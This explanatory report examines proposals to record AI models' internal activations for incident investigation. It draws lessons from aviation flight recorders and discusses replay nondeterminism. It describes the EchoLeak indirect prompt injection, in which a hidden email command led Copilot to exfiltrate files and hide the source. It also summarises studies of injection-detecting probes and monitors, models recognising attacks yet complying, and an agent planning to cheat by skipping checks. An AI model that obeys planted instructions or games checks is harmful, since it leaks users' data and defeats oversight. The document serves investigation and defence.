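# Recording a Model's Internal Activations for Investigating AI Incidents

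## What would an activation recorder keep that ordinary AI logs do not?

An activation recorder is a proposed kind of log for AI systems. Each time a neural network runs, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which the software running the model normally discards almost immediately. A recorder would save some of these values, or summaries of them, so that investigators could examine them after an incident, much as crash investigators use an aircraft's flight recorder. No AI developer has publicly described doing this continuously with a deployed model. Today, developers and their customers mostly keep text: the instructions a model received, the words it produced and the software tools it called.

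The logged text is enough to explain many failures, but it may not have been enough for EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and other Office programs. The startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email while scanning the inbox in the background, follows the instructions, pulls private data out of internal files, and then hides where the instructions came from, all without the user clicking on anything. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants a command where the model will read it instead of addressing the model directly. Microsoft took five months to fix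 the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

Microsoft's one-sentence public description of the flaw, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), gives the type of attack (command injection) and the result (disclosure of information), but nothing about what happened inside the model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could not determine from public information which of two causes was responsible. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Anyone repairing the system would want to know which, because a model that cannot tell whose instruction it is reading needs different training from one that can tell but obeys anyway.

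### How a transformer turns tokens into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, the model maintains a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, which researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to.

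At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms each token's list on its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list, h, by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. If we ignore a rescaling step, the product W·h gives a score for each possible next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually with some randomness controlled by a "temperature" setting and a random seed. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

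Hugging Face's *J-Space* uses the example of a small open model with 34 layers answering the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Answering takes two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight, but the word "spider" need not appear in the question or the answer. If the model does take the intermediate step, the only trace of it is in the activations of the middle layers.

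An activation is any list of numbers that a layer computes while processing a token. Of these, researchers most often save the residual stream.

The key-value cache, or KV cache, holds the "key" and "value" that the model computes for every token at every layer and uses in attention. Keeping the cache during a conversation saves time because the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again, but the software eventually frees the memory for other work. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list activations and the KV cache among the most short-lived evidence an AI system produces, and note that operators rarely preserve either.

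The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. It consists of tokens that the model produces one at a time, just like the answer, so an ordinary text log can hold all of it. The model runs a full pass through its layers to produce each token, but the log keeps only the token.

### What a good log contains now

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organizations, uses "log" for any record generated by using an AI system. The examples it gives are the model's inputs, its outputs (including written reasoning and tool calls), tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

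Ezell and colleagues go further and ask which records an investigator needs to find a cause. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, and they group those causes into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled its inputs. It may have failed to observe something, understand it, decide well or carry out the decision. Ezell and colleagues use the cognitive error labels to describe observable flaws in behavior, without implying a human-like mind.

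Under this scheme, EchoLeak's system and contextual factors are clear, but its cognitive error is not. The system factor is that Copilot's surrounding code caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor is the email. The model may have mistaken the hidden command for a legitimate request, which would be an error in understanding, or it may have identified the attack and obeyed anyway, which would be an error in deciding.

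The framework lists three categories of information needed to test such hypotheses. Activity logs cover the prompts, the outside material the agent read, its reasoning traces and actions, and the inputs and outputs of every other component in the system. System documentation and access includes change logs, the exact model version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and, in serious cases, access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, its state, and any errors it returned. Under the framework, developers should store complete logs by default for an initial period, extend that period if necessary for an investigation, and keep logs longer where agents handle things like purchases or financial decisions.

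A table in the paper divides all this into 18 kinds of information and marks which causes each can help identify. Activations are not among the 18. Only five can help identify cognitive errors. One of these is metadata, and two more, the settings and access to the model, mainly help investigators reconstruct the incident. The other two are the model's written reasoning and what it said and did.

Ezell and colleagues do want investigators to be able to study which internal concepts explain a model's behavior, but they expect investigators to do so by rerunning the same model version in the same environment. It would therefore be unfair to call the omission an oversight. If recomputed activations can always replace saved ones, investigators lose nothing from the missing row, but whether they can is a complicated technical question.

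In practice, logging falls short of even the text-only advice. tianpan.co's *The Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes the logs an engineering team typically finds after an agent's first serious mistake. They contain truncated tool-call arguments and only the latest turn of the user's prompt, and they omit the temperature setting and model version. The tool result that triggered the bad action was too long for the logging system to store. The team therefore can't read or reconstruct what happened, so for many organizations a complete transcript would be a bigger improvement than recording activations.

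### What would settle the EchoLeak question

Suppose the text log is complete and contains the email, the full prompt, every output and any reasoning that Copilot wrote. That reasoning might be enough to explain the incident. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping software checks. But a model can also act on something it never mentions, and they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

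Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, give a partial answer to how often that matters in prompt injection. They ran eight open models through simulated office, banking and travel tasks, some of which had malicious commands planted in the tool results. They recorded the residual stream at one token just before each reply, then used these recordings to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a single property. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that token, and a high sum means that the latest tool result probably contained an injected command.

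The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 AUROC on attacks, tasks and instructions absent from their training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen injected case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer that did best on the test data. The probes also detected injections when the attack succeeded, which matters more to an investigator. Dong and colleagues had another model repeatedly rewrite the planted commands and kept versions that worked on the agent. On those, the probes for two models scored 0.999 and 0.992.

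They then read the reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 634 injected turns that the probe had flagged. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk and still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk. Investigators would not need activations for the first group, because the transcript already shows that the model recognized the risk. A recorder could add something for the second group, which is large enough to take seriously, although one 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how a commercial assistant behaves.

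A high probe score in that second group would still not prove that the model recognized an attack. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separate three facts that people tend to confuse: an injection was present in the input, the model recognized it, and it influenced what the model did. Dong and colleagues trained their probe on whether an injection was present. When they tested 128 candidate descriptions of what the probe was detecting, "prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models. For two of them, the best match was closer to "a tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", which would also be true of a harmless email asking for a reply by Friday. Gupta and Tembey also cite other researchers who found probes that scored well by detecting the text's length, position or source dataset.

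Gupta and Tembey ran five internal detection methods on two open models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each, and scored successful and failed attacks separately. A probe for the presence of an injection scored 0.898 on failed attacks against Qwen3.6-35B but only 0.637 on successful ones. A method that measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the planted one scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. Incidents come from successful attacks, so an investigator who had saved only the first kind of signal would have the weaker evidence about them.

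Whether a model recognized an attack is harder still to determine. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that translates an activation into the words the model is disposed to say. In one example, it showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is close to the evidence needed to answer the EchoLeak question. They call the tool imperfect, partly because it handles only concepts that fit in a single token. In Gupta and Tembey's adaptation, it scored 0.519 on successful attacks against a Gemma model, barely better than chance. That score could mean that the attacks succeeded because the model failed to recognize them, or that the model recognized them and the tool missed it.

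Investigators would have to analyze the saved activations to learn whether Copilot recognized the command. To conclude that it did and complied, they would need a signal that appeared after the model had read the email and before it acted, and that stayed low on ordinary emails containing ordinary requests. To conclude that it failed to recognize the command, they would need to find no such signal and to have measured how often their method misses recognition when it occurs. To show that recognition affected the action, they would need an experiment, such as changing the activation and running the model from that point.

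### The proposal to record activations

The most explicit public case for saving activations along with the text is a short essay, *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, from the research group COAI. COAI's *Notes* page for work in progress credits it to Sigurd Schacht, dates it October 5, 2025, and lists it under "Early Research Ideas". Roboticists had already used the flight recorder analogy. Schacht objects that existing logs of prompts, responses and tool calls "capture what happened, not why".

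The recorder Schacht sketches would keep the model's internal activations, or more readable features that researchers derive from them, which the essay calls internal state trajectories. It would also keep the exact input tokens and tool results, the actions the agent attempted, the scores from any automatic safety checks, and the model version, random seed and hardware. Ezell and colleagues' list already includes most of these other items, but not the activations. Since full capture could take gigabytes for a single query, the design has four levels of detail and relies on recomputing activations where possible.

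Schacht wants the record to serve scientific research as much as accountability. Researchers could rerun an episode with one internal feature weakened to see whether the agent still misbehaves, or compare the same features before and after a round of training. Auditors could examine why the system treated a tool call as permissible.

The essay describes itself as "only a research idea" and reports no prototype or measurements. It lists several obstacles, including storage, private data inside the activations, and small hardware variations that could prevent an exact rerun. Its central promise, that the record would show why an agent acted, depends on interpretability tools at least as much as on storage. The prompt-injection studies published a year later suggest that these tools can often show what information a model had, but much less often what it did with that information.

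Many products and papers called "flight recorders" for AI agents have nothing to do with activations, which causes some confusion. AgentLog, a command-line program for AI coding agents, captures file changes, commands and edits. Its "replay" feature steps through the saved timeline without running the model again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is an academic design for an audit trail that exposes later tampering with logged events from tool-using agents. Both address real weaknesses in ordinary logs, but neither would help investigators determine what a model had recognized.

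### Recording is not monitoring

Some developers read activations while their models run. Dong and colleagues point to OpenAI's activation classifier, which looks for requests on harmful topics, and to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier. These monitors compute a score from the activations and can block or flag a response based on that score. Monitoring doesn't require keeping the activations afterward.

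Dong and colleagues also built a monitor. When the probe's score passed a threshold, their system inserted a short passage of anti-injection reasoning at the start of the model's chain of thought. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. A recorder would have prevented none of those attacks, but it would let investigators ask questions later that nobody thought to ask at the time. A monitor covers only the properties its designers chose in advance. If Copilot had been running a classifier for harmful topics in January 2025, the score would have been little help in detecting a politely worded email asking for files.

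With saved activations, investigators could build the missing probe after the event. This need not take long, since 256 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 on unfamiliar attacks in one of Dong and colleagues' tests. The examples would have to come from the same model, and in most cases only the company running it can arrange that. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the general problem of access with a hypothetical financial firm whose rented AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, logs and tool traces, but only the model's provider can examine the internals. An outside regulator starts without the firm's records or access to the internals.

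Monitoring and recording can share equipment. A saved monitor score is a very small activation record, and Schacht's design uses live checks to trigger the switch from summaries to full capture. For an attack like EchoLeak, that switch would work only if a check reacted to the email before Copilot finished processing it.

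## What have flight recorders taught crash investigators?

Large airliners carry two "black boxes", which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes, describes in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The flight data recorder stores readings from the aircraft, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. The cockpit voice recorder stores sounds, including the pilots' voices, radio calls, engine noise and stall warnings, on four channels. Investigators can often work out the engine speed, or when something failed, from the background noise alone.

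An activation recorder would resemble the flight data recorder more than the voice recorder, because it would store readings from inside a machine. But investigators would mostly use it to find out what information the model had and why it acted as it did. They now use the voice recorder to answer the same kind of question about pilots. Flight recorders have been much more useful for explaining what an aircraft did than for explaining its pilots' decisions.

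### What each recorder stores

US regulators decide in advance what a flight data recorder must store. The federal rule for airliners, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 parameters, from the time and altitude to brake pressure and the force that pilots apply to the controls. Airliners built after August 19, 2002, must record the first 88, each within a set range and accuracy and at set intervals. Some aircraft built before October 1991 need to record only 18. Many recorders store more than the minimum, and some store more than 1,000 parameters, according to the NTSB. The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation.

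Many airliners also have a quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine safety work and which doesn't need to survive a crash. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recorder collects up to 2,000 parameters from engine start to shutdown. Researchers use the data to study hard landings, tail strikes and other events that usually hurt nobody. Schacht has a similar scientific use in mind for activations, which also involves comparing many ordinary runs with a few bad ones. But Xu and colleagues complain that earlier statistical methods were good at detecting hard landings and rarely explained them.

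Cars have a much smaller version of the flight recorder, called an event data recorder. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data such as speed, throttle and braking. It saves that data only when sensors detect a crash, for example because the airbags fire, so it keeps almost no record of normal driving.

### How long the loop should be

A cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up. Once its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. Airlines installed the first ones in 1966, and these held 30 minutes. US rules later required two hours, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised this to 25 hours for new aircraft in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

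Two hours of cockpit audio is enough when a crash destroys the aircraft's electrical system, because the recorder loses power and stops with the important minutes still in memory. After a near miss, the recorder keeps running and can overwrite them. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

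The NTSB had already listed 14 overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations with the same problem. That month, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, and the recorder overwrote the audio of that flight too. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the loss hindered investigators looking into the crew's difficulties in communicating. The NTSB attributed the loss to the airline's procedures for preserving the recording, according to AIN's *FAA SAFO Recommends Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026). The FAA responded with voluntary guidance, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), which recommends that airlines' manuals tell staff to cut the recorder's power after a reportable event by pulling its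 circuit breaker.

A longer loop makes that step less urgent, and it is cheap on a new aircraft. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorders on aircraft already in service would cost roughly $25,000 per aircraft for an estimated 23,273 aircraft, or $582 million before installation, so the FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule. The agency's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* explains that Congress had separately ordered the change for existing airliners by May 16, 2030. New airliners have needed the longer recorders since May 2025, and smaller new aircraft will need them from 2027 or 2029, depending on weight. European rules have required them on large aircraft built since the start of 2021.

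None of these recorders malfunctioned, but the loop was shorter than the time people took to realize they needed the recording. This may be the most useful lesson for anyone designing an activation recorder, because AI incidents can take far longer than a day to notice. With an attack as quiet as EchoLeak, a 25-hour loop could easily have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it.

The alternative is a trigger that saves the data automatically, as in a car. That works for cars because a sensor can easily detect a collision. AI incidents are seldom that easy to detect, and a developer with a monitor that could detect them would probably use it to stop the action.

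### What to put on the list

With a fixed list of readings, investigators know what to expect from any aircraft of a given age, and a manufacturer can't leave out a reading because it might be embarrassing. But whoever writes the list has to guess which readings will matter.

In 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh. Its flight data recorder had not stored the position of the rudder or the pedals. After more than four years, the NTSB attributed the crash to the rudder, which had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. Regulators then expanded the list of data that recorders must store. Boeing 737s built after August 2000 must now record the forces on the cockpit controls, including the rudder pedals, as well as the yaw damper's status, the commands sent to it and the status of a standby rudder valve.

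John Cox, a pilot who took part in the investigation for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), disagreed with people who argued that a cockpit camera would have solved the case by showing whether the pilot was pushing the pedal or being pushed by it. In testimony to the NTSB, which the union reported in *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), he said that investigators with video and no better flight data might have reached exactly the wrong conclusion. The union had its own reasons for opposing cameras, but the physical point seems right. A foot and a pedal move together whichever one is pushing, and only a force measurement can distinguish the two cases. Probes that detect only whether an injected command is present have a similar weakness.

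The list also depends on documents that explain how to convert each recorded value into a physical unit or a state, such as degrees or on and off. The US rule requires airlines to keep these documents, and anyone who has them can read the record. AI researchers mostly lack such documents, and none exist for a model's residual stream. Ezell and colleagues' 18 kinds of information could serve as a first parameter list for AI incidents, but an equivalent list for activations would be much harder to write.

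### Surviving the crash and reading the data

The first cockpit voice recorders would have failed in many of the accidents they were meant to record. While the Federal Aviation Agency (now the FAA) was writing its original rule, crash investigators gave it data on 15 severe accidents. The flight data recorder had broken open in 13 of them, and fire had followed in eight. Those recorders stored their data on metal tape, but the new voice recorders would use magnetic tape, which is much more vulnerable to heat. *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964) therefore required the recorder to be as far back in the aircraft as practicable, since the tail usually suffers less damage, and to be painted bright orange so that searchers could find it. According to the NTSB, a modern recorder withstands an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, half an hour at 1,100°C and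 the pressure 20,000 feet under water, and its underwater beacon transmits for 30 days.

An activation record would face less dramatic dangers than a flight recorder does, but someone would still have to preserve it. In aviation, US rules require the airline to remove the flight data recorder after a serious accident and keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or FAA asks.

After a crash, both recorders go to the NTSB's headquarters in Washington, where a committee listens to the cockpit audio and writes a transcript. The committee usually includes the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the pilots' union and the makers of the aircraft and engines. These groups often have opposing interests, since the manufacturer benefits from a finding of pilot error and the union from a finding of mechanical failure. The manufacturers contribute knowledge that nobody else has, but the NTSB determines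 the probable cause. With most commercial AI models, the developer would in effect be interpreting its own recordings.

### Why pilots demanded legal protection

When US regulators proposed voice recorders in 1963, the pilots' union ALPA feared that employers and the FAA would use the recordings to punish pilots. It asked for a rule limiting their use to accident investigation. The 1964 regulation partly met this request by barring the FAA from using recordings to fine pilots or act against their licenses, though the FAA pointed out that it could not bind the courts. The regulation also allowed, but did not require, a feature that erases the whole tape.

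Congress added limits on public release in 1982, but a Texas judge still ordered the release of a recording from Delta Flight 1141, which crashed on takeoff in Dallas in August 1988, killing 14 people. The pilots survived. On the tape, they joke on the taxiway that a crash might make their conversation public. The recording ends with a scream and the sound of the aircraft breaking apart. After broadcasters played it, the pilots' union, ALPA, threatened to order its members to switch off their recorders. It withdrew the threat when the government promised to seek a new law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The newspaper reported the next day that the NTSB had voted 5 to 0 to express regret at the judge's order, calling the broadcast "lurid entertainment" and a threat to its work.

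Congress passed the law protecting cockpit recordings in 1990. Under the current U.S. Code, the NTSB may not publicly release any part of a cockpit recording. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. Under another section, a party to a lawsuit can obtain the audio only if a judge first reviews it in private and decides that the party can't get a fair trial without it. The court must then limit who may hear it. The same section bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so that investigators can assign a cause without also deciding who owes damages.

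ALPA did not get everything it asked for. Prosecutors can still use recordings against pilots, and so can employers unless a union contract forbids it. When the FAA proposed the 25-hour rule, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some worried that pilots would speak less freely to each other, which could cause accidents. Others worried that investigators would hear recordings of earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that it could not use the recordings to impose penalties and had no control over what airlines did with them once it returned them. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, still wants crews to be able to erase recordings, and cites cases in which the media obtained recordings or airline staff listened to them for internal purposes.

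The protections exist partly because pilots were able to turn the recorders off. Companies that run AI models have even more control, since they decide whether to record activations at all. A company that expects plaintiffs to use the recordings against it has a good reason not to make them. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, similarly said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that organizations needed protection from enforcement action before they would share aviation data. But shielding AI companies from liability would be a much larger concession than keeping a pilot's last words off the news, so the argument for protecting pilots doesn't automatically justify it.

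### What the recordings can settle

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. Investigators learned from automatic maintenance messages that the airspeed readings had disagreed, but this could not explain why the aircraft fell. In May 2011, searchers recovered both recorders from a depth of about 3,900 meters, with their data still readable. The data showed that the autopilot had disconnected after ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, that one of the pilots had then pulled the nose up, and that the aircraft had stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the water. France's investigators would probably never have established that sequence without the recorders. They still needed a separate group of human-factors specialists to consider why three trained pilots had failed to recognize a stall, and the group could offer only likely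 explanations.

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said in its preliminary report that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after takeoff. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't.

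A year later, the investigators were still working on the explanation. Claims Journal's *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (2026) describes a July 2026 court filing in which the bureau said it had prepared a transcript of the voice recording and conducted a psychological autopsy, an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from interviews and records. It had interviewed other Air India 787 pilots and crew members who had flown with the two men, and was still waiting for an analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit. Early on, US officials thought the recording supported the theory that the captain cut the fuel, while the bureau said it was too early for definite conclusions. The psychological autopsy shows that the investigators did not consider the recordings sufficient, but it is not evidence that either pilot acted deliberately,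 because the filing did not identify its subject or disclose any findings.

In 1964, the airlines' trade association warned that a tape could mislead investigators if a pilot said that the approach lights were not visible, then saw them a moment later and said nothing. The Federal Aviation Agency agreed that fragments could mislead, but required the recorders because it expected them to help in most cases. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (3)*, an ALPA spokesman complained of people who pore over every comma and hesitation in a transcript and "read tea leaves with it". People could overinterpret a model's written reasoning in the same way. Activations might help by showing something that the model did not write down, much as the fuel switch readings helped investigators check what the pilots said. But the switch readings did not reveal a motive, and activations might not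 either.

Recordings also do little for safety if nobody publishes the results. In November 2026, Mark Searle of the airlines' trade association IATA said that only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules lead to a published final report, and that the share was not improving. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports his complaint and the usual excuse, a lack of expert staff. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect somebody brought the aircraft down on purpose. China had not published its final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash, and it was unclear when India would publish the one on Flight 171. Agencies can release data quickly when they choose to, as US investigators did in September 2026, three days after a cargo plane crashed in Miami (Rose, 2026, *Investigators release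 information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash*).

### Black boxes for robots and AI systems

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. They argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal status, because investigators would otherwise struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. A later project, RoboTIPS, set out to develop an ethical black box for social robots, which interact with people in places like homes and hospitals.

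CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, turned the proposal into a general design pattern for responsible AI, the *RAI Black Box*. It describes a device that continuously records sensor data, internal status, decisions, the behavior of the system and its operator, and the effects, all with times and locations. In an automated car, the device would record the driver's actions as well as the software's. CSIRO lists privacy as the main drawback and leaves the hardest choices to the designer, including what to record and where to store it.

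In a robot, "internal status" can mean a battery level, a motor temperature or which of several programmed behaviors is active, and an engineer can read any of these directly. In a large neural network, it could mean activations, but neither proposal explains which ones to save or how to interpret them. The pattern therefore describes well what an investigator would like to have, but offers little help in building it.

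The most important difference between investigating a plane crash and investigating an AI incident is that the AI incident can often be rerun. Nobody can fly Flight 171 again with the same two pilots in the same state of mind. The NTSB can turn flight data into a computer animation, but it can't recover readings that the recorder didn't store, so regulators keep requiring longer recordings and more parameters. A developer that has kept the full transcript and the exact model can often feed the same text through the model again and recompute the activations. It can also change one sentence of the email and see whether the model still obeys. If this works reliably, an AI company may need to save far less than an airline does.

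## Can activations be recomputed later instead of stored?

In principle, anyone who has a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the tokens it has read so far can recompute its activations, because they depend on nothing else. This is the strongest objection to storing activations, and it is why Schacht's recorder, in the COAI essay, would mostly save a checksum of the model and a hash of the input instead. Investigators can use these to confirm that they have the right model and input, but they can't recreate either one from them, so someone still has to keep the weights and the tokens.

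### Why sampling doesn't matter

The randomness in how a model's next token is picked might seem to rule out an exact replay. Write θ for the weights, x₁ to xₜ for the tokens so far, and hₜ for the residual stream at some layer after the model has read token t. Then

hₜ = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ).

The random draw only affects which token becomes xₜ₊₁. If the log contains xₜ₊₁, an investigator can feed it to the model without repeating the draw, so the seed is unnecessary. A replay can also be much faster than the original run. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model can process the whole transcript in parallel instead of one token at a time.

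AI developers already recompute activations routinely in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. One program, the inference engine, generates the responses, and another, the training engine, runs the same tokens through its own copy of the model to calculate how to adjust the weights. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) is one of many papers that rely on it. Training can become unstable if the two engines disagree, so researchers have studied in detail how a replay can differ from the original.

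### What a replay needs

A replay must use exactly the same weights as the original run. Developers may update a model without changing its name, and a customer's version may include an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a specific purpose. Some systems also steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations. A replay without the adapter or the steering would show the activations of a slightly different model. The numerical format must match too, because rounding the same weights to 8 bits instead of 16 changes every later calculation.

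Recomputing activations also requires the exact tokens, which the text alone doesn't determine. A tokenizer splits a word in one standard way, but a model can write the same word using different pieces. If the log contains only text, tokenizing it again may produce tokens the model never generated. The system described in *T1* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer terminal, avoids this problem by passing the original tokens to the training engine and discarding the re-tokenized copy.

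Investigators also need everything else the model read, including the system prompt, the tool results and any images in the form the model received them. When the conversation in a long agent run outgrows the amount of text the model can handle, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. The log then has to include the summary and the point at which it replaced the original text, because replaying the full conversation would give the model information it no longer had when it acted.

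### Why the same calculation can give different numbers

Even with all of this, a replay may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 1,230 and 23.4. The sum is 1,253.4, but a machine that keeps three digits would store 1,250. Similarly, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

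Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between runs of a language model mainly to changes in the number of other people using the server. People often blame the graphics processors (GPUs) instead, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives identical results every time.

A server groups requests from different users into batches. When a batch is large, each core can compute complete sums alone. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum across several cores and add up the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. In one demonstration, the lab computed the same row of a matrix product alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the answers differed by as much as 1,669. That is small relative to the largest numbers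 being added, since each answer was the sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million. Still, an investigator would have to know how busy the server was to reproduce the original rounding, and an ordinary transcript doesn't include that.

These small differences can change what a model writes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of SGLang, a program for running language models. In one test, which ran prompts of various lengths in random batches, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that outputs in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment matched for 102 tokens and then diverged.

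Replay is more reliable than such figures suggest. When a model writes freely, a rounding error that changes one token also changes the input for every later token, so the model can end up giving a different answer. In a replay, the investigator supplies the original token at each step, so the text stays the same and the activations contain only small errors.

Investigators could reduce the errors further by doing the replay's arithmetic with more digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation seen with 16-bit formats. But if the original model ran in 16 bits, a 32-bit replay would leave out rounding errors that were part of the original run. Several 32-bit replays could therefore match each other and still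 differ from what the model computed during the incident.

A better solution is to make the original run repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab explains how to write GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though these programs run somewhat slower. SGLang has a deterministic mode based on the same idea, and in LMSYS's tests it always produced the same output for the same prompt. This works best if the investigator uses the same equipment as the original run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a different GPU model, driver or software library can also change the low-level results, so someone investigating an incident a year later may need an old GPU as well as the old weights.

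### When a small error changes the interpretation

Rounding errors probably don't matter for most purposes. A probe's score is s = w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b come from the probe's training. If the replayed activation differs from the original by a small vector e, the score changes by w·e. If a probe flags a prompt injection when the score exceeds 0.5, a change of 0.01 won't affect the result for an original score of 0.93, but it might for a score of 0.504. Investigators can check for this by replaying the transcript at several batch sizes and distrusting any finding that changes. A stored activation would give them the exact score, although a score that close to the threshold is weak evidence anyway.

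Rounding errors matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, a design common among large language models. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and picks only the top few. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives a hypothetical example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in the original run but to experts 2 and 8 when the training engine reprocesses it. The two activations then differ by more than rounding because different weights produced them. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that uses only one expert at a time, where a routing change replaces the whole selection. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025),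 these routing changes also make the final outputs differ more.

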